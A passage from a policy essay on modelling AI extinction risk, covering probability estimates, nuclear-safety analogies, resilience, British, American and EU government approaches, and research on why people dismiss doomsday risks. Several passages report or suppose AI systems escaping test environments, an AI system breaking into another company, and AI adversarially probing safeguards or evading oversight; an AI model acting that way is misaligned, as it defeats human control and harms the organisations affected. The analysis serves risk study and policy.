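For AI, the formula mostly weakens reassuring estimates. Suppose an analyst reads RAND's work as showing that the risk is one in a million, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the list of scenarios omits the one that matters, in which case the risk is 1%. The combined risk is then about one in 1,000, a thousand times the original estimate. Alarming models can also be wrong, but allowing for that changes the estimate much less. If a model's estimate is 5%, the chance that the model is flawed is 50%, and the risk would be only 0.1% if it were, the combined risk is 2.55%. The formula could cut the 5% estimate by more than half only if the chance of a flaw were above 50%. Analysts must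 still use their judgement to estimate the risk if the model is wrong.

### Missing scenarios and clever opponents

People who accept all this may still think that modelling AI extinction does more harm than good. A number calculated from a diagram looks more scientific than a guess, even when it is only several guesses multiplied together. WASH-1400 justifies this worry. Its press release put the chance that a reactor accident would kill someone living nearby at one in five billion a year, and left out the uncertainty. Lewis and colleagues recommended that where data are lacking, analysts should state the limits of their knowledge and give at most an upper or lower bound. A model of AI extinction should go further and leave any overall figure out of its summary, because the summary is what ministers and journalists will read.

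The problem of missing scenarios is harder to solve. Lewis and colleagues thought that no set of trees could be complete, even in principle, and asked analysts to show with reasonable assurance that they had left out only small risks. Reactor engineers can do something like this because a reactor is a known machine and its minor mishaps reveal faults nobody had thought of. AI analysts have to allow for systems that do not exist yet. They could acknowledge the missing scenarios with a branch labelled "other", but that branch might contain most of the risk.

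Multiplying failure rates is even less reliable when an opponent can adapt. Unlike a faulty valve, a terrorist looks for the weakest point in a reactor, and an AI system with aims of its own might do the same. If three safeguards each miss one attempt in ten, independently of one another, only one attempt in 1,000 gets past all of them. But if all three have the same blind spot and the attacker finds it, almost every attempt will succeed. This is again common-cause failure, but here the attacker is searching for the common cause. Analysts can pay people to attack the safeguards and estimate how much effort a successful attack takes. They should not multiply failure rates from tests in which nobody was trying to get through.

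### Resilience instead of prediction

These difficulties lead some people to prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand shocks and recover from them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want to rely on making every model safe or on keeping models from people who would misuse them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged governments and companies to strengthen society's ability to adapt, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* offers resilience as a way to avoid drastic controls on AI.

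The case for limiting the damage from AI accidents is strong when people can recover from them, and it doesn't depend on an estimate of p(doom). In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026), a RAND researcher, expects AI to cause frequent accidents that each cost millions to billions of dollars, well below the level of a national catastrophe. A country that limits those costs could gain more from AI than the country that developed it first.

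It is less clear whether resilience is still neglected. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience, according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026). But one foundation's pledge does not by itself protect anyone, and it does not show how much governments spend. In December 2026, *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warned that American infrastructure operators were adopting AI faster than they could guard against its risks.

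The argument is weaker for extinction, because nobody recovers from it. Resilience can help only by stopping a disaster from going that far, for example through disease surveillance that catches an outbreak early or refuges that keep some people alive. Choosing between such measures requires some idea of how the disaster would unfold. Backup generators protect a hospital from an attack on the power grid but do nothing about an AI system that controls the army. Kapoor and colleagues do not argue against modelling, and a government that took their advice would still need scenarios to decide what to be resilient to.

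### What is useful without the final number

A causal chain can show how much a measure would help even when nobody knows the total risk. If a safeguard halves the chance of any one of Carlsmith's six steps and leaves the others unchanged, it halves the total, whether that was 1.6% or 12.7%. Researchers can sometimes test a safeguard's effect on one step, even though they can't measure the total risk. For example, they can measure how often a monitoring system catches an AI agent that breaks its instructions.

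If there are several routes to disaster, the analyst also has to estimate each route's share of the risk, and a mistake there can lead the analyst to rank the wrong measure first. A good model would therefore show which estimates could change the ranking, since those are the ones worth improving. It would also state its assumptions clearly enough for outsiders to challenge them. Lewis and colleagues found WASH-1400 so hard to follow that few reviewers could trace a calculation from start to finish.

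WASH-1400 was right, however, that small coolant leaks and human error contributed a good deal to the risk, at a time when regulators were more worried about large pipe breaks. Lewis and colleagues complained in 1978 that the regulator's research and rules did not adequately reflect this. In March 1979, ten weeks after the Commission disowned the study's overall estimate, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, coolant drained away, and operators who misread the signs cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the reactor core melted. According to Wellock, the accident restored the study's reputation because it resembled what the study had found. But the findings had been available for more than three years, and the regulator had not changed its priorities enough in response.

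## How governments treat the risk now

As of December 2026, no major government appears to have published a model of AI extinction risk with all five features of serious modelling: a named scenario, a causal pathway, a range of probabilities, an estimate of what measures would change, and an official responsible for acting on the results. Several governments' work has some of these features. Britain has a well-developed system for scoring national risks, but that system leaves out loss of control over AI. The US Congress ordered an assessment of existential risk in 2022, and the European Union expects AI companies to do much of the modelling.

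### How Britain scores a risk

Britain's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They put its likelihood in one of five bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%, and score its impact from 1 to 5. The likelihood covers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but only two for attacks, because attackers' intentions change faster. The pandemic scenario, in which half the population falls ill, has a likelihood of 5–25% and an impact of 5, or "catastrophic".

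This method is poorly suited to extinction risks. Officials discard the most extreme outcomes at the start, and no score is higher than 5, so a disaster that killed everyone would score the same as a national power cut. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for an earlier edition, describes the impact scale as logarithmic. That lets it cover a wide range of disasters, but all those above the threshold for a 5 still get the same score.

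The likelihood bands are more useful because they are wide enough for rough estimates. The table shows three published estimates of AI extinction risk as five-year probabilities, assuming the risk is spread evenly over time.

| Estimate | Chance over five years | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament: 0.38% by 2100 | 0.02% | 1 (below 0.2%) |
| AI experts in the same tournament: 3% by 2100 | 0.19% | 1 (below 0.2%) |
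| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic: at least 10% within a decade | 5.1% | 4 (5–25%) |

Hubinger's figure would place AI extinction beside a pandemic. The tournament's figures would place it in the lowest band for likelihood but still the highest for impact. Officials would also have to decide which period to use, since an AI system with aims of its own is neither an accident nor a human attacker. Over two years, Hubinger's 10% becomes about 2%, one band lower.

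### Acute and chronic risks

British officials class AI as a chronic risk, so they do not score it in this way. Chronic risks, which also include climate change and antibiotic resistance, are lasting problems that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. An acute risk is an event with a beginning and an end, such as a flood or a terrorist attack, that calls for an emergency response.

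The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025 covers 26 chronic risks. The government judged that the usual estimates of probability and impact work less well for these risks, and used workshops and future scenarios instead. The four pages on AI cover biased decisions, lost jobs, disinformation, cyberattacks and the possible design of biological weapons. They contain no probabilities and do not mention loss of control of AI.

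In February 2026 Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied to a parliamentary question about whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In his reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he did not say whether it would. He pointed out that the 2025 register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps its own register of AI risks, which includes loss-of-control scenarios, but he did not describe them or say how likely the department thinks they are.

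The new edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July and lists 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. In *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), the Cabinet Office announced seven additions, including interference in the democratic process, cyberattacks on water and police systems, and a "digital resilience failure" based on the worldwide computer outage of July 2024. Loss of control was not among the additions it described. AI appears mainly as something that makes cyberattacks faster and easier.

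Officials responsible for an acute risk must also show how chronic risks, including AI, could make it worse. The pandemic entry could therefore include an AI-designed virus. This requirement is less likely to capture an AI system that acts against everyone's wishes, because no acute entry covers that event.

The chronic label suits passive loss of control, in which people hand over one decision after another, but not a sudden escape. Britain already treats the long-term trend in climate change as chronic and scores heatwaves and floods as acute. It could do the same for AI by adding one acute entry for a loss-of-control incident. Officials would then have to write down a scenario and choose a likelihood band, though the entry would not be a model of extinction.

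### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, a research body founded in 2023 and part of the science department, does most of the British government's technical work on loss of control. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks abilities an AI system would need to escape, such as the early steps towards copying itself. According to the House of Lords Library, one of the institute's teams designs and tests safeguards to stop AI systems from undermining human control, and another funds research into making AI systems behave as people intend. A separate unit, the Central AI Risk Function, works with the institute to coordinate efforts to reduce AI risks. The government also commissioned RAND to study how to detect, escalate and contain a loss-of-control incident.

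This work provides evidence about parts of a causal pathway and about how well particular safeguards perform, but it hasn't produced a published probability. On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though they were "highly uncertain". They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. This is a serious warning from a body that tests the systems, but "could" is compatible with a chance of 1% or 90%, so a minister can't use it to decide whether AI deserves more money than pandemics.

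Ministers have also been slow to define the danger. In March 2026 the government was asked how the science department defined loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition. Kanishka Narayan's reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gave no definition, but described the institute's research and a fund of up to £27 million for alignment work. By October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) was describing loss of control as a risk "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". That is much broader than Bengio and colleagues' definition, which covers only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

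In a statement on 7 September, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament about a series of AI agents that had broken out of their test environments. He said that existing good security practice, with thorough monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. This is only partly reassuring, because one of them happened at the AI Security Institute, which knows the dangers better than most organisations. The government has committed £115 million to two new programmes, one on AI and biological security and one to build a team that can respond to incidents involving AI agents.

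In October the UK government also promised to look at how companies might report near misses, and to consider changing its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from loss of control of AI. Near-miss reports would be especially useful to people who model AI risk, because they have few incident records like those that reactor engineers learn from.

Narayan doubts that such incidents lead to extinction. He told Fortune that he took the warnings from AI companies seriously, but that the logical steps needed to make them an existential question were "quite significant and severe", as Ahmed reports in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'* (2026). He may be right, and a published model of those steps would let other people check them.

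The UK government's closest published work on this risk is *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five scenarios from the Government Office for Science. They range from a "slow burn" to a take-off that poses severe risks. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* reports that officials hope departments will use them as a shared baseline, though the Government Office for Science stresses that they are not a statement of policy. The scenarios are a useful starting point because they describe how advanced AI might be and what the country might look like, but a planner would still have to work out how any of them could end in disaster.

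### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Burnham called for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 group of large economies will adopt during Britain's presidency in 2027. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office set out the compact's four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks; and the public should be confident that AI does more good than harm.

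The compact is still a proposal, and the G20 leaders do not meet under British chairmanship until November 2027. Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait that long. The White House has reportedly urged G20 members to avoid new global rules. Business Quarter reported in December 2026 that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI bill, although his party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful models.

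The more immediate change is a new Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham chairs. With this committee, Britain can plausibly say who is responsible. But the committee is meant to promote AI's opportunities as well as manage its dangers, and the government has not said it will commission an estimate of extinction risk.

### American law

The United States has gone further in law. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required a risk assessment, which Willis and colleagues at RAND published in 2024. It covers AI along with asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, climate change and nuclear war.

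The act allowed the analysts to omit a probability for AI, because it calls for an estimate of a particular threat only where one is feasible and credible. A bigger weakness is that the act requires a new report only once every ten years, which may be often enough for volcanoes but is far too slow for AI. Analysts writing in 2024 could not have considered the incidents of summer 2026.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make the work continuous. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar companies from releasing the most advanced systems unless they took part. Officials would collect data on the likelihood of incidents, including loss of control, and the energy secretary would propose a permanent oversight system to Congress. The department is a sensible choice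 because it already runs the laboratories that maintain American nuclear weapons. But Congress has not passed the bill, and in autumn 2026 senators were still arguing over what a federal AI law should contain.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as a model evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish their methods for assessing these risks and report serious incidents. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally.

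SB 53 puts loss of control into law and designates an office to receive reports of it. Its threshold suits a law about accidents, but a disaster that kills 50 people and one that kills 8 billion both count as catastrophic, so a company could comply fully without ever considering extinction.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred name for AI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Their voluntary commitments cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), as well as protections against AI systems getting into places they should not (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary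 safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Zachary Basu summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

In October Trump, who had recently dismissed warnings of extinction, created a task force on AI under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place. The agreement may improve how companies manage their systems, but it doesn't require anyone to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

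### Europe and the international report

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring a full model of the risk. Signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each one, they must write scenarios, model how the harm could happen, and estimate its probability and severity. They must then show that their safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, name the people responsible, and report to the European Commission's AI Office.

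Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. But the code is one way to comply with duties under the EU's AI Act, and the Commission can fine companies that neglect those duties. The risk estimates have more serious limits. A company may express a probability in words instead of numbers, and it decides what level of risk is acceptable. It also assesses one model at a time. If ten companies each judged that their model had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chances were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be nearly 10%, which no single company's report would show.

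In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues describe how people might lose control of AI. They judge that current systems lack the abilities this would require, although those abilities are improving. They report that specialists disagree widely about the likelihood. They give no estimate of their own and make no policy recommendations. More than 30 countries supported the report, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. This restraint probably helped so many governments to support it, but leaves each of them to decide what the evidence implies.

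The table applies the five features to loss of control, because hardly any of these bodies considers extinction separately.

| Body or document | Scenario | Pathway | Probability | Effect of measures | Responsible official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK National Risk Register | No | No | No | No | No |
| UK science department's AI register | Yes | Not published | Not published | Not published | The department |
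| UK AI Security Institute | In part | In part | No | In part | No, it advises |
| RAND assessment under the 2022 act | In part | Yes | No | In part | Yes, but only to coordinate |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, if passed | Yes | In part | Yes | In part | The energy secretary |
| California's SB 53 | In outline | Left to companies | Left to companies | Left to companies | Receives reports |
| White House accord | No | No | No | No | Company boards |
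| EU code of practice | By companies | By companies | By companies, perhaps in words | By companies | The AI Office |
| International AI Safety Report | Yes | Yes | No | In part | No |

Probability estimates are the most common omission from government assessments of AI extinction risk, and few officials have a duty to act on those assessments. Poor evidence partly justifies leaving out probabilities, but the lack of responsible officials is harder to excuse, since a government can appoint one without knowing how likely extinction is.

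### Who should do the modelling

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require the leading AI companies to assess risks, undergo outside testing, and host evaluators inside their laboratories. The law would let the government block training it judged too risky. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

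David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The worry is reasonable. If a mandatory assessment cost $20 million, it would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with sales of $20 billion but half the revenue of a rival with sales of $40 million. Large companies also know more about AI than the officials who would write the rules, so they could steer those rules towards tests that their own models pass.

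But a law can reduce the first problem by exempting small companies from its heaviest duties, as SB 53 does. The waiting period would also hurt the leading companies most, because it would give their rivals time to catch up. And if companies have too much influence over rules, the voluntary accord is no improvement, since it lets them choose their own auditors. The charge of capture is a good reason to keep companies from controlling the assessments, but it has little bearing on whether the government should require them.

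Evidence suggests that who chooses and pays an auditor affects how honestly the auditor reports. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied factories in Gujarat, India, which normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The chance of losing control of an AI system is far harder to measure than smoke, so a biased assessor of AI would be even harder to catch.

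Several proposals would give AI assessors this kind of independence. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an American plan from 2026, would have government agencies and national laboratories set hazard levels for AI, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities. The levels would cover loss of control, and independent examiners inside the companies would check that safeguards matched them, an arrangement borrowed from federal oversight of large financial institutions and nuclear power plants. The Federation of American Scientists argues in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that people should not have to accept the results of AI on "institutional faith". In Britain, a letter published by UK Parliament asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough after an OpenAI system broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

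Independent assessment is difficult because companies hold most of the evidence. An outside assessor needs access to their models and records, as well as staff who could earn far more working for them. Britain's institute has relied on companies' cooperation to see models before release. The government promised in January 2025 to establish the institute in law, but had produced no bill a year later.

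Companies should supply the evidence about their own systems, independent examiners should check it, and a government should combine the results. Only a government can add what companies do not know, such as how well the power grid would survive an attack or how quickly hospitals would notice a new virus. The government would also need to keep the modellers apart from officials whose job is to promote AI. The Atomic Energy Commission, which started the Reactor Safety Study, was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. Congress split the two jobs in 1974, while the study was still under way.

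## Why people dismiss doomsday scenarios

Many voters and officials dismiss the risk of human extinction from AI. People who dismiss a doomsday scenario may think it impossible, think it unlikely, avoid thinking about it, or accept it but care more about other problems. None of these groups is likely to press a minister to act, but different things would change each group's mind.

| Response | Example | What might change it |
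|---|---|---|
| Thinking it impossible | A programmer believes that software can never have aims of its own | A demonstration that it can |
| Thinking it unlikely | An engineer puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 | Evidence for a higher figure |
| Avoiding the thought | A father turns off a programme about AI because it upsets him | A less distressing way to learn about it |
| Ranking it low | A nurse puts the chance at 5% but would rather fund hospitals | Evidence that the money would do more good elsewhere |

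Few people seem to think human extinction is impossible. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Three of the studies were surveys, in which about three-quarters of participants gave at least a 1% chance that humanity would die out within about a century, from any cause. The median estimate was 5% in the United States and 15% in China, though the difference could be due to chance.

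People's answers depend on what they are asked. In an earlier study that Coleman and colleagues cite, only 3.1% of participants expected extinction within 100 years. The two results are compatible, because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance still expects humanity to survive. But people who have never considered the matter may also say 5% just because it sounds small. *The End of the World*, a project that the Oregon Research Institute began in 2025, describes the existing literature on these beliefs as "scanty", and most of it concerns extinction in general rather than extinction caused by AI.

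### How bad people think extinction would be

People might treat extinction as a low priority because they don't think it much worse than other disasters. Parfit predicted that most people would see a larger difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of humanity than between that war and extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They used 80% instead of 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the outcomes, and those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the first and second outcomes differed more than the second and third.

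In a world of 8 billion people, the catastrophe that kills 80% causes 6.4 billion deaths, and extinction adds 1.6 billion. Anyone who counts only deaths will therefore find the first difference, between no catastrophe and 80% dying, four times as large as the second, between 80% dying and extinction. People who care most about humanity's future will find the second difference larger, which the researchers call finding extinction "uniquely bad". The table shows what share of each group found it uniquely bad.

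| Group | No prompt | Reminder to consider the long term | Promise of a very good future |
|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| American public | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | – | 77% |
| People whose main cause is reducing existential risk | 86% | – | 95% |

Parfit's prediction was right, but adding a few sentences to the question changed many people's answers. One version included a reminder that humanity could recover from the loss of 80% of people but not from extinction. The other described a long future without war, crime or depression, which humanity would reach even if 80% of people died.

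Two more versions tested whether sympathy for the victims drew attention away from the future. When the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people, 44% of the British sample found extinction uniquely bad. When it made people sterile without killing them, 47% did. The zebra result held up in the American sample, but the sterility result was too weak to rule out chance.

These results do not show that the 23% were right and everyone else was careless. On a person-affecting view, preventing future people from existing does not harm them, so the majority's answer is correct. The reminder may also have led some participants to say what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Promising participants a very good future changed the scenario, so a different answer does not necessarily mean that the earlier one was a mistake. In a blog post also called *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert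 concludes that people's views on the subject may be unstable, partly because most have thought little about it.

The findings also explain less about why people dismiss doomsday scenarios than they seem to. Someone who thinks extinction is only slightly worse than the death of 6.4 billion people still has an overwhelming reason to prevent it. In a separate American sample, 78% called extinction bad, and participants felt strongly that humanity needed to prevent it (an average of 6 out of 7).

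### Where extinction ranks

People give extinction risk a much higher priority when they consider it alone than when they compare it with other issues. In Coleman and colleagues' first American survey, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's "very highest priority". The median participant thought the world spent 2% of its income on this and should spend 11%. But when another American group ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

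That average probably reflects a split, with many participants placing extinction near the top of the list and many others near the bottom. The standard deviation for extinction, a measure of how widely answers spread, was 2.73 places. It would have been only 2.29 if participants had put extinction in each of the eight places equally often.

Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be to deserve the highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China, far above respondents' own estimates of the risk. This threshold was higher than the person's own estimate for 71% of the American respondents and 64% of the Chinese respondents.

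Researchers tried to change people's priorities in two experiments. In one, with 1,000 Americans, half the participants first considered a threat to everyone in a city of a million people and said how likely it would have to be to deserve top priority. This lowered the median chance of extinction they required for top priority from 20% to 9.5%. But their later choices between reducing extinction risk and improving services such as healthcare and education hardly differed from those of the other half.

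In the other experiment, about half of 568 Americans received 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying a probability by a loss. One exercise concerned a volcano that was unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands. Most of the trainees learned the method, but their priorities were almost identical to the untrained group's. The training lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction to 5%, compared with 12% in the untrained group, so even fewer of them thought extinction likely enough to be the top priority.

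Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but their own data give reason to doubt this. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour current problems) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), participants who received no intervention averaged +0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second. Both samples came from the same recruitment website, two months apart. Priorities seem to have changed little in response to the interventions but more in response to some difference between the questionnaires.

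A low ranking can also be sensible. In the first American survey, 92% thought that humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly, but Coleman and colleagues did not ask how much a given sum would achieve. The nurse who would rather fund hospitals may accept a 5% chance of extinction but doubt that another billion dollars would change it. People who give extinction risk a low ranking may still care whether humanity lasts. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that people preferred a small population lasting a very long time, such as 1 million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that ended sooner.

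### Examples, thresholds and large numbers

Other explanations concern how people judge probability. Wiener blames the neglect of rare catastrophes partly on the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall examples. Nobody can recall an example of extinction. In a 1973 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman read out lists of 39 names. Some lists contained 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others contained 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Of 99 people who heard them, 80 wrongly thought the sex with the famous names was more numerous, because those names were easier to remember.

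But recent examples do not always make people more cautious. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, had people decide in each of 15 rounds whether to insure an imaginary house against a flood, with real payments for a few participants. After a flood in the fourth round, participants became about 6 percentage points less likely to buy insurance in the next round. A flood in the eleventh round made almost no difference. Some may have assumed that another flood was not yet due, an error known as the gambler's fallacy.

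People may also treat a very small chance as if it were zero. In a laboratory auction, people bid for insurance against a 1% chance of losing $40, an expected loss of 40 cents. Some bid nothing, others bid far more than 40 cents, and few bid close to it. This split persisted through 50 rounds. In a similar auction with $4 at stake and a higher chance of loss, the average bid was close to the expected loss.

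The idea that people ignore chances below some threshold goes back at least to *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1977). Participants imagined drawing a ball from an urn of 1,000. In one urn, a single ball would make them lose 1,000 points. In another, 250 balls would each make them lose 4 points. The expected loss and the insurance premium were 1 point for both urns, but people preferred to insure against the smaller, more likely loss.

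That result may be largely due to the urns. In *To Insure or not to Insure*, Theil gave 118 students in Vienna similar choices but expressed the losses in money and the chances as losses per thousand. About 60% insured against the rarest and largest loss, and only 28% against the most common and smallest. People don't seem to have a fixed threshold below which they ignore every danger, though some do ignore some small chances.

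People's response to a risk also depends on the period over which it is stated. In the flood experiment, 62% of people who were told that the chance of a flood was 1% a year bought insurance at first, compared with about 77% of those who were told that it was 26% over 30 years, which is the same risk. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, among people who lived in flood-prone areas. A 5% chance of extinction over a century is about 1 in 2,000 a year if the risk is spread evenly. The two figures are equally accurate, but the annual one is easier to ignore.

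Wiener's mass numbing is one case of scope insensitivity, a weak response to the size of what is at stake. In the 1990s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. Participants wanted 11 times as many lives saved for the same money, apparently because they were judging the share of people saved as well as the number.

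The experiment with the city of a million people shows the same pattern. Suppose someone would give the city top priority only if its destruction were certain. If they cared only about expected deaths, they should give humanity top priority at a 1 in 8,000 chance of extinction, because humanity is 8,000 times larger. The participants who had just considered the city still required a median chance of 9.5%, about 760 times higher. Some may have had good reasons for requiring a higher chance, since only one problem can come first and expected deaths aren't all that matters. Even so, it seems unlikely that many of them fully accounted for the difference in size.

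### Avoiding thoughts of death

Some people may dismiss the risk of human extinction from AI because they cannot bear to think about it. The best-known account of how this might work is terror management theory, which psychologists built on the ideas of the anthropologist Ernest Becker. *Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19* explains that, under this theory, people would live in terror of death if nothing protected them from the thought of it. The theory holds that they protect themselves by belonging to a culture that gives them a sense of permanence and by feeling that they are valued members of it.

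According to the theory, people react differently to conscious and unconscious thoughts of death. When they are consciously thinking about death, they push the thought away, perhaps by turning off the news, or tell themselves that they are not at risk. When the thought has faded from consciousness but still affects them, they defend their culture more strongly. If the theory is right, a warning of extinction should be especially hard to bear, because extinction would end every culture as well as every life. This last point is conjecture, and researchers have had trouble confirming the theory itself.

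In the central experiment of terror management theory, from 1994, Americans who had reflected on their own deaths showed a stronger preference than others for the writer of an essay praising the United States over the writer of one criticising it. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 1,550 participants in 17 laboratories and could not reproduce the effect. Some laboratories designed their own versions and others took detailed advice from the original researchers, but neither group found the effect. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, by Sætrevik and Sjåstad, also found no such effects among 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans.

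The timing of the study may have affected its results. In an earlier account of *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff (2019) note that the American laboratories collected their data around the election of Donald Trump in 2016, and that one of the original researchers would not have run the study then. They accept that the effect may appear only in certain political climates, but think that defenders of the theory now need to demonstrate it convincingly.

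Hundreds of earlier studies had seemed to support the theory. *Managing the Terror of Publication Bias* (Chen, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 643 to 825 of them, depending on the analysis, and concluded that some probably reflect real effects but many results may be false. The typical study had only about 28 people in each group. The review recommends far larger studies that assume a smaller effect.

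Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) is harsher, arguing that researchers published the studies that worked and left out the others. It estimates that only about 8% of all the studies, published or not, would be expected to produce a statistically significant result, compared with 5% by chance alone. It concludes that the published results could all be false, though the data do not prove that they are.

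These failures concern loyalty to one's culture, so they do not settle whether people push frightening thoughts away. Another large replication, *Registered Replication Report Study 3 From Trafimow and Hughes 2012* (Rife et al., 2025), comes closer to that question. It tested 3,447 people in 11 countries and found that reminders of death bring death-related thoughts to mind. The thoughts were easier to detect immediately than after a delay. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption* points out that this contradicts the assumption that people suppress such thoughts at once and that the thoughts return later.

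People can still avoid a subject for simpler reasons, such as the mathematician Gowers's fear of what believing in the risk would oblige him to do. His account can't show how common this is, and the research on AI is little help. For *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*, Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026) interviewed 13 people and asked them to imagine a cyberattack that disrupted daily life. Participants often felt powerless and regarded the rise of AI as inevitable. The researchers had no control group and did not ask about extinction, so their study can suggest ideas for research but is not evidence that people are in denial.

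### Self-interest and embarrassment

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence partly by whether one likes what it implies. There is good evidence of it in opinions about climate change. In a 2014 experiment by the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, Americans read the same scientific forecast of rising temperatures along with different proposals for dealing with it. Although the proposal had no bearing on whether the forecast was true, 22% of Republicans accepted the forecast when the proposal involved government regulation, and 55% did when it relied on the free market.

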